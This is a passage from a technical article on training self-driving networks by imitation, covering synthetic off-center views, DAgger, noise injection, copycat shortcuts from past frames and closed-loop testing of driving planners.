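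The benchmark's lane-keeping score is the most relevant to drift. The planner-labeled examples raised it by 3 to 14 points on displaced views, to about 60 out of 100. Even the planner with perfect knowledge scored only 74, because a car that starts 2 m off center can't return to its lane immediately. Comfort got worse in some networks. For example, LTF's score for consistency between successive plans fell from 71 to 43 on the displaced views.

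The displaced test views and the extra training views both came from Gaussian splatting, so a network could have learned to use traces of the rendering found in both. NVIDIA's experience makes this concern hard to dismiss. All four networks also improved on the benchmark's real images, by 0.8 to 5.0 points, so rendering artifacts can't explain the whole gain. But those images start from human drivers' positions and hardly test recovery. Recording one lane along both edges, as NVIDIA did, would be a better test.

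Image quality had a small effect on GTRS-Dense's score. Tian and colleagues normally discarded scenes whose rendered pixels were typically off by more than about 11 brightness levels out of 255. Training the model on those rejected scenes instead of an equal number of good ones lowered its score by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. It still beat the version trained on real data alone.

Gao, Chen and colleagues reconstructed scenes from 4,305 short recordings of risky, dense traffic. A network that had already learned to imitate human drivers from 2,000 hours of driving practiced in 3,968 of these scenes, and the other 337 were kept for testing. During practice, the network chose its own actions and was penalized for hitting something, straying too far from the human driver's path or pointing too far away from it. Any of these also ended the attempt, because the images usually became too noisy to learn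 from.

| Final stage of training | Collisions | Strayed from human path or heading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| Practice only | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| Four steps of practice to one of imitation | 8.9% | 6.3% |

The mixture reduced the number of scenes with collisions from about 77 of the 337 to about 30, but the number in which the car strayed fell only from 22 to 21. The network learned from practice to avoid other vehicles but drifted almost as much as before, perhaps because 2,000 hours of imitation had left little drift to correct. In the test scenes, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, which was also the main defect of the training scenes.

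### Where the simple warp is enough

None of these methods improves much on the flat-ground method for rotations, because a plain warp already renders them correctly except at the edges of the image.

For sideways shifts, the best choice depends on how far the car must move and what the network has to detect. A network that only follows a lane mostly needs the road surface, which the flat-ground warp places correctly on a flat road. The warp's accuracy depends on the camera's height and angle, which an engineer can measure once, whereas a depth network can make a different mistake in every frame.

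The shifts can also be small if the network is good. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, a 20 cm shift makes posts lean by about 8 degrees and puts the top of a post 20 m away 2 pixels out of place. At 60 cm, the lean is 22 degrees and the error is 6 pixels. Because these errors follow a known formula, engineers can predict them and test whether a network relies on them.

These replacements need far more computing than flat-ground warping. ALVINN's workstations made 14 warped views in each 2.5-second training cycle. Cao and colleagues needed one to two hours to reconstruct each scene, and comma.ai needed a network with 2 billion parameters. That effort would be hard to justify for a small robot on a marked path or a project with a few hours of video.

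The simple warp is a poor choice once the network must also estimate the distance to other vehicles, because it distorts anything that rises above the road.

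## Is it better to collect the system's own mistakes?

With view synthesis, an engineer has to guess how far off center the network might go before it has driven anywhere, and software makes images for those positions. The alternative is to let a trained network drive and collect new training data in the places it actually reaches. This is called on-policy data, where the "policy" is whatever picks the actions, in this case the network.

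On-policy data includes the positions the network actually drifts to, but collecting it on a road means letting an unfinished network steer a car. Whether that is worth doing depends partly on how much harm an uncorrected mistake does.

### How errors can grow with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task. Their result makes these assumptions:

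- The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. For example, a step might cost 1 if the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise.
- In the situations that the expert encounters, the imitator picks a different action from the expert with probability ε.
- In all other situations, the imitator may do anything.

The imitator's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an intuitive derivation. Suppose that the imitator never finds its way back after a mistake. A mistake on the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake on the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of about ε, so the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

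ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

That is half the formal limit, but it grows in the same way, because doubling the length of the drive doubles both the chance of a mistake and the time a typical mistake can spoil.

### When one mistake costs less

Most drivers who are half a meter off center return to the middle within a few seconds. For tasks like this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a smaller upper limit on the imitator's extra cost. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over right after it, the imitator's extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

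In this formula, ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, not the ones the expert reaches. An expert's ability to recover therefore doesn't help a network that never learned to copy the recoveries.

Suppose a network makes one mistake per 10,000 images and runs at PilotNet's 30 images per second. Suppose also that an expert needs two seconds to undo any mistake, so u is 60. The table gives the two limits and the expected number of bad steps if the network never recovers from its first mistake. The last column assumes that the network is equally accurate in the positions it drifts to.

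| Length of drive | Never recovers | Limit εT² | Limit uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images (33 seconds) | 48 | 100 | 6 |
| 2,000 images (67 seconds) | 187 | 400 | 12 |
| 10,000 images (5.6 minutes) | 3,679 | 10,000 | 60 |

In the last row, the εT² limit would hold even if every step were bad, so it gives no information. For drives this long, a useful limit requires an error rate measured off center.

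### Why steering doesn't fit the formula

These limits count mistakes, which makes sense if the imitator chooses from a short list of actions. But a steering command is a number, and the network's number almost never equals the human's exactly. If every difference counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and both limits are useless. For steering, the size of the error matters, and so does whether the system makes it larger.

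Theoretical work from the last two years shows how quickly errors can grow. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that an error can double with every step in the worst case, growing 1,024-fold in ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* explains how errors can grow exponentially even in a system that would settle down on its own. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose corrections steady that system but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, so a learner that copies the expert closely will destabilize one of them, even though doing nothing would be safe in both.

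A car is less sensitive than these examples. In the earlier model of a car that corrects with a lookahead of 2.5 seconds, suppose the network ignores its heading and steers away from the center as strongly as it should steer toward it. A car that starts 10 cm off center and parallel to the lane is then a meter off after about five seconds. The offset grows exponentially, but it doubles about every 1.2 seconds, or 37 images, instead of every step. If the network made no correction at all, the car would stay 10 cm off center. Exponential growth requires steering that increases the offset, and training only on centered images does nothing in particular to prevent that.

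*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also reports that plain imitation avoids runaway errors if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path and the expert's own corrections keep the system stable. Off-center views artificially spread out the demonstrations.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured error growth instead of assuming a rate. Across twelve tasks, he added a small error to one action of a simulated robot arm and tracked whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. Most changes were too small or too uncertain to classify, but among the clear cases, deviations grew more often than they shrank. Letting the trained network react to the deviation rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Goyal concludes that recovery needs its own training. Pomerleau had reached the same conclusion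 with the Navlab, though driving is quite different from handling objects.

### DAgger: let the network drive, then ask the expert

The best-known way to collect on-policy data is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the uTε limit. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first network on the recordings.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it reaches.
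3. Have the expert provide the correct action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new network on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever network performs best.

In an optional version of step 2, software randomly chooses between the expert's action and the network's, favoring the expert in early rounds. This prevents a poor first network from filling the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

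Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The program steered a kart at a fixed speed on a track floating in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. It received a 25-by-19-pixel color image and calculated its steering with a linear formula, which is even simpler than ALVINN's network. A person supplied the correct steering with a joystick. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images.

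With ordinary imitation, more laps from the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were too similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an older method, which also collected data where the learner drove but mixed the resulting controllers at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds. At five steering updates per second, fifteen laps take only about 50 minutes. But the program trained and raced on a single track, and a fall did no damage.

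DAgger's theoretical guarantee is weaker than this experiment might suggest. It says that at least one of the trained networks will stay within roughly the uTε limit, where ε is now the lowest error that any one network of that type could achieve on all the collected data. If the network is too simple to learn the recoveries, ε stays high. The proof also assumes a kind of error function that neural networks don't have, and it requires on the order of uT rounds. That is 60,000 rounds for the 33-second drive in the table, while fifteen were enough in the game. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also notes that the guarantee doesn't cover performance with limited data.

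In some tasks, DAgger can't help at all. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed problems in which the learner keeps meeting situations that were not in its training data, and a single one can leave it unable to recover. In these problems, the learner's total error grows with the square of the task's length, whether or not it can ask the expert questions. They stress that this is a worst case. On a road, the view from 30 cm off center resembles the view from 25 cm, so an example of one helps with the other.

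Collecting the system's own mistakes helps more in some systems that are actually unstable. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, in a model of a plasma, training on the states the learner itself reaches reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial.

### Steering a car that doesn't respond

Step 3 of DAgger is awkward for people because, in its simplest form, the expert turns a wheel that has no effect on the car while the network drives. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by turning the wheel a little, seeing what the car does, and adjusting. Without that feedback, a driver who wants to move half a meter left can't tell when to straighten the wheel.

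Mixing the expert's commands with the network's doesn't fix this. The car obeys the driver only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. Drivers may then overcorrect or change their habits, and those changes end up in the labels. Two drivers who are each stable alone can also become unstable when control switches between them.

Kelly and colleagues let the human decide when to take over. The network drives until the person judges that the car is in an unsafe position. The person then steers it back and returns control. The software records labels only while the person is in charge, so every label is a steering command the person gave while the car was responding to their steering.

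Kelly and colleagues compared this takeover method with DAgger and ordinary imitation on a two-lane road where the driver had to weave around a parked car about every 30 m. The network received measurements such as its distance from the lane edges instead of images. All three methods started with the same network, trained on 10,000 human commands, and then added up to 2,000 commands in each of five more rounds. On eight simulated test roads, the network trained with the takeover method improved faster and more steadily than the others, as measured by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the network had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay had spoiled the labels, although they didn't test this separately.

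They also collected data with a real car and simulated obstacles. One person drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals while a safety driver watched the road. The method depends on a person noticing trouble in time, so the researchers advise against using it where people can't react quickly enough.

### Disturbing the driver on purpose

Noise injection collects real recoveries without letting the network drive. Software adds errors to the steering while a person drives and corrects them. The label is the person's command, not the disturbed command that reached the wheels. This avoids the problem Pomerleau worried about, that a network would learn to copy deliberate swerves.

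*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to choose the size of the disturbance. The researchers record demonstrations with some initial noise, train a network on them, and measure how far its commands are from the expert's. They then match the noise to the pattern of those errors, scale it to the error they expect from the finished network, and record more demonstrations. For a single steering command, the pattern is the average squared error.

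In a simulation in which a humanoid learned to walk, DART matched DAgger's results with as little as a third of the computing time. Disturbing the expert lowered its walking score by only 5% during data collection, whereas the partly trained networks that DAgger had to run scored 80% below the expert. Networks that far below the expert would often drive badly on a road. Laskey and colleagues also had four people train a real robot to grasp objects in a cluttered space, and adding noise during the demonstrations improved the robot's performance by an average of 62% over ordinary imitation.

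Newer work suggests that the noise may not need to match the network's errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, combined undisturbed demonstrations with others that had plain random noise added, collected once in advance. In a simulated running task, this performed about as well as DAgger and DART. Using the disturbed commands as labels led to very poor performance. The experts in these simulations were trained networks, so the experiments didn't test whether the disturbances would tire or annoy a human demonstrator.

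For a car, how long each error lasts matters as much as its size. In the earlier lane-keeping model, which processes 30 images per second, a constant steering error pushes the car about 12 times as far off center as random errors of the same typical size that change with every image, because the random errors mostly cancel out. Noise that matches the network's average error but changes on every image would therefore cause little of the drift that a steady bias causes. Noise added to steering should last long enough to move the car, like the brief pushes in Codevilla and colleagues' CARLA recordings. Those pushes had mixed results, and the tests were too small to show how much they help.

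ChauffeurNet creates the disturbance in software by displacing the car on a map. The software then fits a smooth path back to the original route and uses it as the label, so no one has to correct the car. The quality of the recovery is therefore limited by the quality of that path.

### When software plays the expert

A simulator can run DAgger without a human driver. comma.ai's training works much like this, because the driving network steers the simulated car and software supplies the path back. No one is at risk, and the labels don't depend on a person turning a steering wheel that is disconnected from the car, but every image is synthetic.

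The two projects that trained networks in reconstructed streets chose starting positions differently. Gao, Chen and colleagues let their network practice from positions it had reached itself, while Tian, Li and colleagues used displacements chosen in advance, as ALVINN did. Both approaches helped, but the projects differ in too many ways to show whether a network's own positions are better than preselected ones. Tian and colleagues did show that preselected positions still help networks far larger than ALVINN.

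### What each method requires

The table compares the methods on five points.

| Method | Who supplies the label | Whose mistakes it covers | Images | Risk on the road | New data for a new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View synthesis | A formula or marked lane center | Those the designer expects | Altered | Ordinary driving only | No |
| ChauffeurNet's disturbed paths | A fitted curve | Those the designer expects | Redrawn maps | Ordinary driving only | No |
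| Noise injection | The driver, while in control | Random ones, sometimes sized to the network's | Real | Moderate | Only if its errors change a lot |
| DAgger | An expert who is not fully in control | The network's own | Real | High | Yes, to cover its new mistakes |
| Human takeover | The driver, after taking over | The network's own, once they look unsafe | Real | High, but supervised | Yes, to cover its new mistakes |
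| Practice in a simulator | Software | The network's own | Synthetic | None | Yes, but without new driving |

The last column matters to a group that changes its network often. On-policy data from an old network stays correct, since the right steering from a given position is the same whichever network reached it. But the data covers the positions the old network reached, and a redesigned network may reach different ones. NVIDIA could train any number of PilotNet versions on the same recordings and use software to make new off-center views for each version overnight.

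View synthesis compares even better on risk. ALVINN learned in about four minutes of ordinary driving, with a person in control throughout. Several rounds of DAgger on a public highway would have required someone to supervise the van while it was still learning to stay on the road.

### When a fixed guess is good enough

View synthesis can be understood as a fixed guess at the positions the car would reach under DAgger. For lane keeping, the guess is fairly easy because a steering error can only change the car's offset and heading. Zhang and colleagues' theory offers some support for guessing. Mistakes reach the system through its controls, so random disturbances to those controls produce the largest deviations in the directions where errors grow fastest. A learner that already stays close to the expert needs only examples of recoveries near the expert's path, not recoveries from its own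 particular mistakes. However, the theorem covers real recoveries by a real expert, not warped images with calculated labels.

The lane-keeping model gives some idea of what a good guess looks like. Over a long straight drive, the car's offset and heading are uncorrelated: it is as likely to be moving away from the center as back toward it. Drawing shifts and rotations independently, as Pomerleau did, is therefore reasonable. If the steering errors are random from image to image, the typical sizes are related by

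typical heading error = √2 × typical offset / lookahead distance

Pomerleau's shifts of up to 0.6 m had a standard deviation of 0.35 m. At 5 miles per hour, the matching heading error is about 5 degrees, fairly close to the 3.5-degree standard deviation of his rotations, which went up to 6 degrees. At 55 miles per hour, it is less than half a degree, so most of his rotated views showed the road from angles the van would rarely reach.

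A guess can also miss something important. Ross and colleagues trained another program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often ended up pressed against an obstacle, where it hadn't learned to jump. DAgger corrected this by collecting examples from the places where the program got stuck. Someone designing small deviations from the expert's path might not have thought to include those places.

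NVIDIA's first guess at how the Husky would drift was similarly incomplete, since it included shifts but no rotations. Bojarski and colleagues discovered this by letting the network drive and watching where it went wrong, which is the second step of DAgger. They then revised the synthetic views instead of labeling what the robot had seen. This worked because one kind of deviation was missing and they knew how to simulate it.

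For a car that only has to stay in its lane, guessing the network's mistakes in advance is good enough if the simulated views cover how far its errors can take the car off-center, the labels steer the car back, and the network learns to use the road instead of distortions from the warping. Letting the network drive is most useful for checking the last condition. When a safety driver takes over from a drifting car, the camera has just recorded an unwarped off-center view. A few hundred such images could have revealed that PilotNet was relying on the distortions, even if the images weren't used for training.

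## Which self-caused input changes can be foreseen?

Lane drift is an unusually easy mistake to prepare for. Pomerleau and NVIDIA could both make examples of it before their networks had driven a meter, because four conditions held:

- **The deviation has few dimensions.** An offset and a heading error describe where a drifting car is in its lane.
- **Geometry predicts the new image.** From those two numbers and the camera's position, software can calculate where each patch of road will appear.
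- **A simple rule gives the right response.** The car should return to the lane center, whatever the road looks like.
- **Small errors can be undone.** A car half a meter off center can usually return within seconds, and nothing is lost.

NVIDIA at first left out rotations on the Husky, even though it had only two dimensions to consider. Other self-caused changes are harder to foresee because they don't meet one or more of these conditions.

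### A drifting car has a past

ALVINN and PilotNet steered from one image at a time, so an off-center image only had to match what the camera would see at a single moment. Many newer networks also receive earlier frames or a record of the car's recent motion. For these networks, offset and heading don't determine the whole input, because it also depends on how the car got there. At 25 m/s, a car that is half a meter off center may have drifted for nearly six seconds with a heading error of 0.2 degrees, or for just over one second with an error of 1 degree, and the camera records a different sequence in each case.

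Shifting only the latest frame by half a meter would make the car appear to jump sideways at an impossible 15 m/s, assuming 30 frames per second. The network could also work out the correction from the size of the jump, as ALVINN did from the smear in its shifted images. Shifting every frame equally removes the jump but, like video from a side camera, shows a car that never drifted. To show drift consistently, each frame must show the view from the next point along a drifting path.

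Past frames also bring a problem that better views don't solve. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. The human brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. A network that repeats the human's previous action is wrong only when the human switches from braking to accelerating. In a one-minute recording at ten frames per second, that is one mistake in 600 frames. But when this network drives, it repeats its own previous action, so it never stops braking.

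They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can recover the previous action from its inputs. Ordinary driving nearly always meets the first condition, and a few past frames are often enough to meet the second. LeCun and colleagues avoided the same shortcut by giving DAVE images from only one moment.

Copying is a form of causal confusion, in which a network treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recordings well but is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the network brakes.

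In an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, researchers trained the same network with and without the car's past positions. The network given past positions predicted held-out driving better, with an error of 0.83 instead of 0.99, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had roughly twice as many collisions, though the number varied a lot between runs. These problems arose even though the training data included examples of the expert recovering from disturbances.

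Wen and colleagues looked for copying more directly in six simulated robot tasks. They gave imitators two successive observations and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move. Yet in five of the tasks, imitators did better with two observations than with one, because a single observation didn't show how fast the joints were moving. Removing the history is therefore not always an option.

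To fix this, they trained a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal signals, and penalized the imitator for keeping any information about the previous action that wasn't also in the next action. This improved performance in all six tasks, but they found no significant improvement when the inputs were images.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem an ongoing hazard and notes that no one has shown that a fix for one version works on another. *BPP* (2026), a robotics paper, adds that long histories contain misleading patterns besides the previous action.

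How a planner is trained strongly affects whether information about the car's own motion helps or harms it. *CarPlanner* (2025) reports that randomly hiding the car's past positions and speed helped a planner that learned by imitation but harmed one that learned by trial and error. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that information about the car's own motion hurt planners that had learned only from recordings but helped its own planner, which had practiced driving in a simulator. A likely reason is that practice exposes a network to the results of copying its own past behavior, which training on recordings never does.

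### Speed errors don't show in a single image

PilotNet avoided speed errors by leaving speed to the car's cruise control. The image from a car going 2 m/s too fast can be identical to the image from a car at the right speed, because the error shows only in the spacing between frames or on the speedometer. A network that controls speed therefore needs multiple frames or a speedometer reading, which are also the inputs that make copying possible.

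The views are also harder to make. Suppose a person drove at 10 m/s and we want to know what the camera would have recorded at 11 m/s. After five seconds, the faster car is 5 m further along. No recorded frame shows the view from that place at that moment, because the recorded car got there half a second later. The frame it took there would be good enough on an empty road, but a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s would appear 2.5 m too far along.

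No simple rule supplies the label either, since the right speed depends on the bend, the traffic light and the car in front. Some errors also can't be undone. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 56 m to stop if it brakes gently at 2 m/s², and 14 m if it brakes hard at 8 m/s². If it is still travelling at 15 m/s when it is less than 14 m from a stopped car, no braking label can prevent the collision.

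*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines such a failure in Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that describes its reasoning in words and then plans 6.4 seconds of driving. In simulations built from real recordings, the car ahead was made to stop instead of driving on. In the 24 scenes where the model's car had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the undisturbed runs but still hit the stopped car in 13.

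In separate tests in CARLA, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image data whether an obstacle was present, so the model had not simply overlooked the obstacle. But removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The images had much more influence on steering.

The collisions show that the model responded too little to what was in front of it. The factor of 12 is weaker evidence of this. Even a good planner needs its current speed to predict where it will be in six seconds, so removing that information would disrupt it too.

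Cercola and colleagues point out that human drivers rarely find themselves closing in on a stopped car and still needing to brake, so recordings contain few examples. A network that brakes too late creates a situation its human teachers avoided, just as a network that drifts in its lane does. When the researchers adjusted the plans using the obstacle's exact position, the model avoided all 13 collisions. In CARLA, the remaining failures occurred when there was too little distance left to stop.

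### Other drivers react

If a car drifts toward another, the other driver may brake or move over, and altered recordings can't show that reaction. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* calls this the counterfactual problem. Each nearby driver adds more possible changes, and what a person will do can't be calculated from geometry.

Canevaro and colleagues give some idea of its importance. They compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark based on real city driving, in which planners receive a map and the positions of other road users instead of images. In one version of the test, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. In the other, a simple car-following rule controls them, so they respond to the car being tested. These are the scores out of 100:

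| Planner | Traffic repeats the recording | Traffic reacts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 77.0 | 7.3 |
| PLUTO, without its refinement step | 88.9 | 78.1 | 10.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 82.8 | 7.1 |
| Flow Planner | 90.4 | 83.3 | 7.1 |
| DriveMLP | 90.4 | 86.5 | 3.9 |

The first four planners learned from recordings, while DriveMLP trained in simulation. The simulated traffic never reacted to it, so DriveMLP's smaller drop can't come from training with reactive traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the other planners relied on patterns in the recorded traffic that disappear once the cars react.

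Some of the drop may come from a general change in traffic rather than from the planners' mistakes. Cars that follow a rule drive differently from people even around a perfect driver, and the test does not separate this difference from the cars' reactions to the planner.

Many closed-loop tests do not simulate other vehicles' reactions to the tested car. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever that car does, although the paper acknowledges that they should ideally respond.

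### A new position hides different things

Suppose the far corner of a parked van is 10 m ahead of the camera and 1.5 m to the right. At 20 m ahead, the line of sight past that corner is 3 m to the right, so a pedestrian standing 2.8 m to the right at that distance is just visible. If the car drifts half a meter to the right, the van hides the pedestrian.

The flat-ground warp wrongly keeps the pedestrian in the picture by moving the pedestrian's pixels along with everything else. Shifting the view to the left causes the opposite problem, with pixels missing as in the earlier side-camera example.

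None of this matters much for lane following. Bojarski and colleagues mention that one camera position can show parts of the road that another can't, but consider the differences small beyond the first few meters. The label doesn't depend on what is behind the van, because the lane center doesn't move.

Occlusion does matter for a network that also has to brake. Suppose the human driver saw a pedestrian near a parked van and slowed down. If the van blocks the view from further right, a good 3D reconstruction would hide the pedestrian, and the label would call for braking with no visible reason. A more accurate image therefore makes this label harder to learn. The right response would be general caution near parked vans, but the network wouldn't learn this from a rule that only leads the car back to the human's path.

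### When a better controller made the driving worse

The car's position also depends on the controller. Bojarski and colleagues improved PilotNet's network and controller separately, so a controller that followed the predicted paths more closely could expose faults in them and temporarily make the driving worse.

They don't specify which faults became apparent, but another of their observations suggests how this can happen. Bad labels sometimes made PilotNet's output path jiggle from frame to frame, but the car still drove reasonably well because it responded too slowly to follow every jiggle.

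Suppose the predicted path swings 20 cm to the left and right once a second, and the car follows it with a simple lag. The size of the car's own swing is

20 cm / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

where f is the number of swings per second and τ is the lag in seconds. With a lag of one second, the car swings by only 3 cm. A better controller with a lag of 0.2 seconds lets through 12 cm. The predictions are equally bad in both cases, but the slow controller hides the problem. A path that is always 20 cm too far left would put the car 20 cm off center with either controller.

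This matters to anyone who approves a network separately from its controller. If engineers replace the controller and rerun the network on the old recordings, every output will be the same as before, because neither the network nor the images have changed. Only a closed-loop test of the network with the new controller can detect the problem.

NVIDIA intended PilotNet's path to work with an independent controller in different cars, so the combination of network, controller and car was likely to change. An approval could still cover the network alone if it stated its limits: how far off center the tests took the car, how quickly the controller responded and how closely it followed the path. Testers could vary these properties in simulation. comma.ai does something similar in training by varying the steering delay and wind in its simulations.

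With the new controller, the car could still deviate only by being off center or pointing the wrong way, so the existing training views might have covered its movements. NVIDIA could foresee these types of error but not their size, which depended on the network and the controller together.

### What off-center views could not fix

Off-center views prepare a network for changes in the car's position but don't vary anything else in the scene. In Pomerleau's ditch example, the training images showed the ditch on the right of the dirt road. The warp that produced the other fourteen views moved the road and the ditch together, so the ditch stayed on the right and its position always indicated the correct steering. Mirroring the images and the steering commands would have broken this pattern on a single-lane road, but Pomerleau doesn't mention trying it. He recommended exposing networks to a wider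 variety of situations.

Pomerleau's thesis describes the same problem in a network trained on a two-mile stretch of highway with grass along the left side. The grass appeared as a dark triangle in the corner of the image, and the triangle's size indicated the van's position so reliably that the network made little use of the lane markings. The network's steering error more than doubled on test images with a guardrail in place of the grass. Passing cars made the van swerve toward or away from them, depending on their brightness.

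More driving would not necessarily have helped. Bridges and guardrails were rare, so a network could lower its total error by relying on the grass, even if this caused a few large mistakes.

Pomerleau first tried adding random noise to every pixel. This made the steering worse, because it obscured the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He then developed what he called structured noise, which adds or alters whole objects:

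1. For three out of every four presentations of an image, the software picks a starting pixel, usually near one of the upper corners, where roadside objects and passing cars tend to appear.
2. If the pixel belongs to an existing feature of a plausible size, such as the patch of grass, the software gives the whole feature a new brightness.
3. Otherwise, it usually draws a new feature of uniform brightness around that pixel.

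To give a new feature a realistic shape, the software uses the network's own weights. It picks one of the four hidden units at random and includes pixel i in the feature if

α·|wᵢ − wₛ| + (1 − α)·(distance from i to s) ≤ T

Here, s is the starting pixel, wᵢ and wₛ are the weights that connect the two pixels to the hidden unit, and T is a threshold. Pomerleau chose α at random between 0.1 and 0.3. The distance term keeps the feature compact, while the weights make it follow shapes the network has learned to detect, such as lines running toward the horizon. This also makes the feature as disruptive to the network as possible for its size.

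A network trained with structured noise steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest. On the road, the network trained without it drove four miles before a bridge with concrete barriers made it swerve and the safety driver took over. The network trained with structured noise crossed that bridge, and its best run was 21.2 miles. Pomerleau doesn't say how many attempts each network had, but crossing the bridge is good evidence that the method dealt with the problem it was meant for.

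The 21.2-mile run ended when the width of the road changed. The noise had prepared the network for objects beside the road but not for changes in the road itself. Pomerleau foresaw some external changes without listing every object, by describing roughly where the objects appear and how big they are, but anything outside that description could still cause errors.

PilotNet's failure at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show was similar. The training recordings from the course included pavement, gravel, grass and movable obstacles, but the team had made them in rainy weather and with the original banners, so every off-center view made from them had the same light and surroundings. New recordings with the missing conditions fixed the problem, but only after the car had failed. They also had to cover only one closed course, which is much easier than covering every road.

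### Could practice replace the list?

Some researchers would argue that listing deviations in advance is the wrong approach, and that with enough data or a good enough simulator, the network will meet its own mistakes during training. There is strong evidence for part of this view. comma.ai tested three versions of its driving network in a separate simulator, starting the car slightly out of position:

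| Test | Trained on recordings | Practiced on reprojected video | Practiced in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good position in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

Of the three networks, the one trained on recordings had the lowest error on recordings but drove worst. The reprojection and world-model versions also steered real cars for 500 users over about two months. Drivers had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with the reprojection version and 52% with the world-model version.

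Canevaro and colleagues isolated the effect of practice by training the same small network in different ways. On the nuPlan test with reacting traffic, the network scored 32 after plain imitation and 87 after practice that rewarded it for staying close to the human's path and speed. This practice didn't require anyone to list the mistakes the network might make.

More data can also reduce the harm from past frames. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 networks on robot-arm tasks with different amounts of data and history. With little data, long histories worsened performance on several tasks. The gap between long and short histories shrank with more data, and on one easy task it never appeared. One common type of network often failed with long histories, although the difference between network designs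 also narrowed with more data.

But more data can't remove every shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case where copying one of the inputs gives exactly the right answer on all the training data, so more examples only reinforce the shortcut.

The comma.ai results are also better evidence for practice than for learned simulators in particular, because the network that practiced on reprojected video did just as well in the lane tests. The engineers still used some foresight. They chose the steering delays and other disturbances for the simulated cars, and they limited the information passing through the network because they knew the network might exploit flaws in the images.

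A simulator can also fail to carry out the network's commands fully. When comma.ai tested its world model by commanding a half-meter shift, the generated video showed a smaller one. The engineers had to choose that shift themselves, so testing a learned simulator still requires a list of deviations, even if training no longer does.
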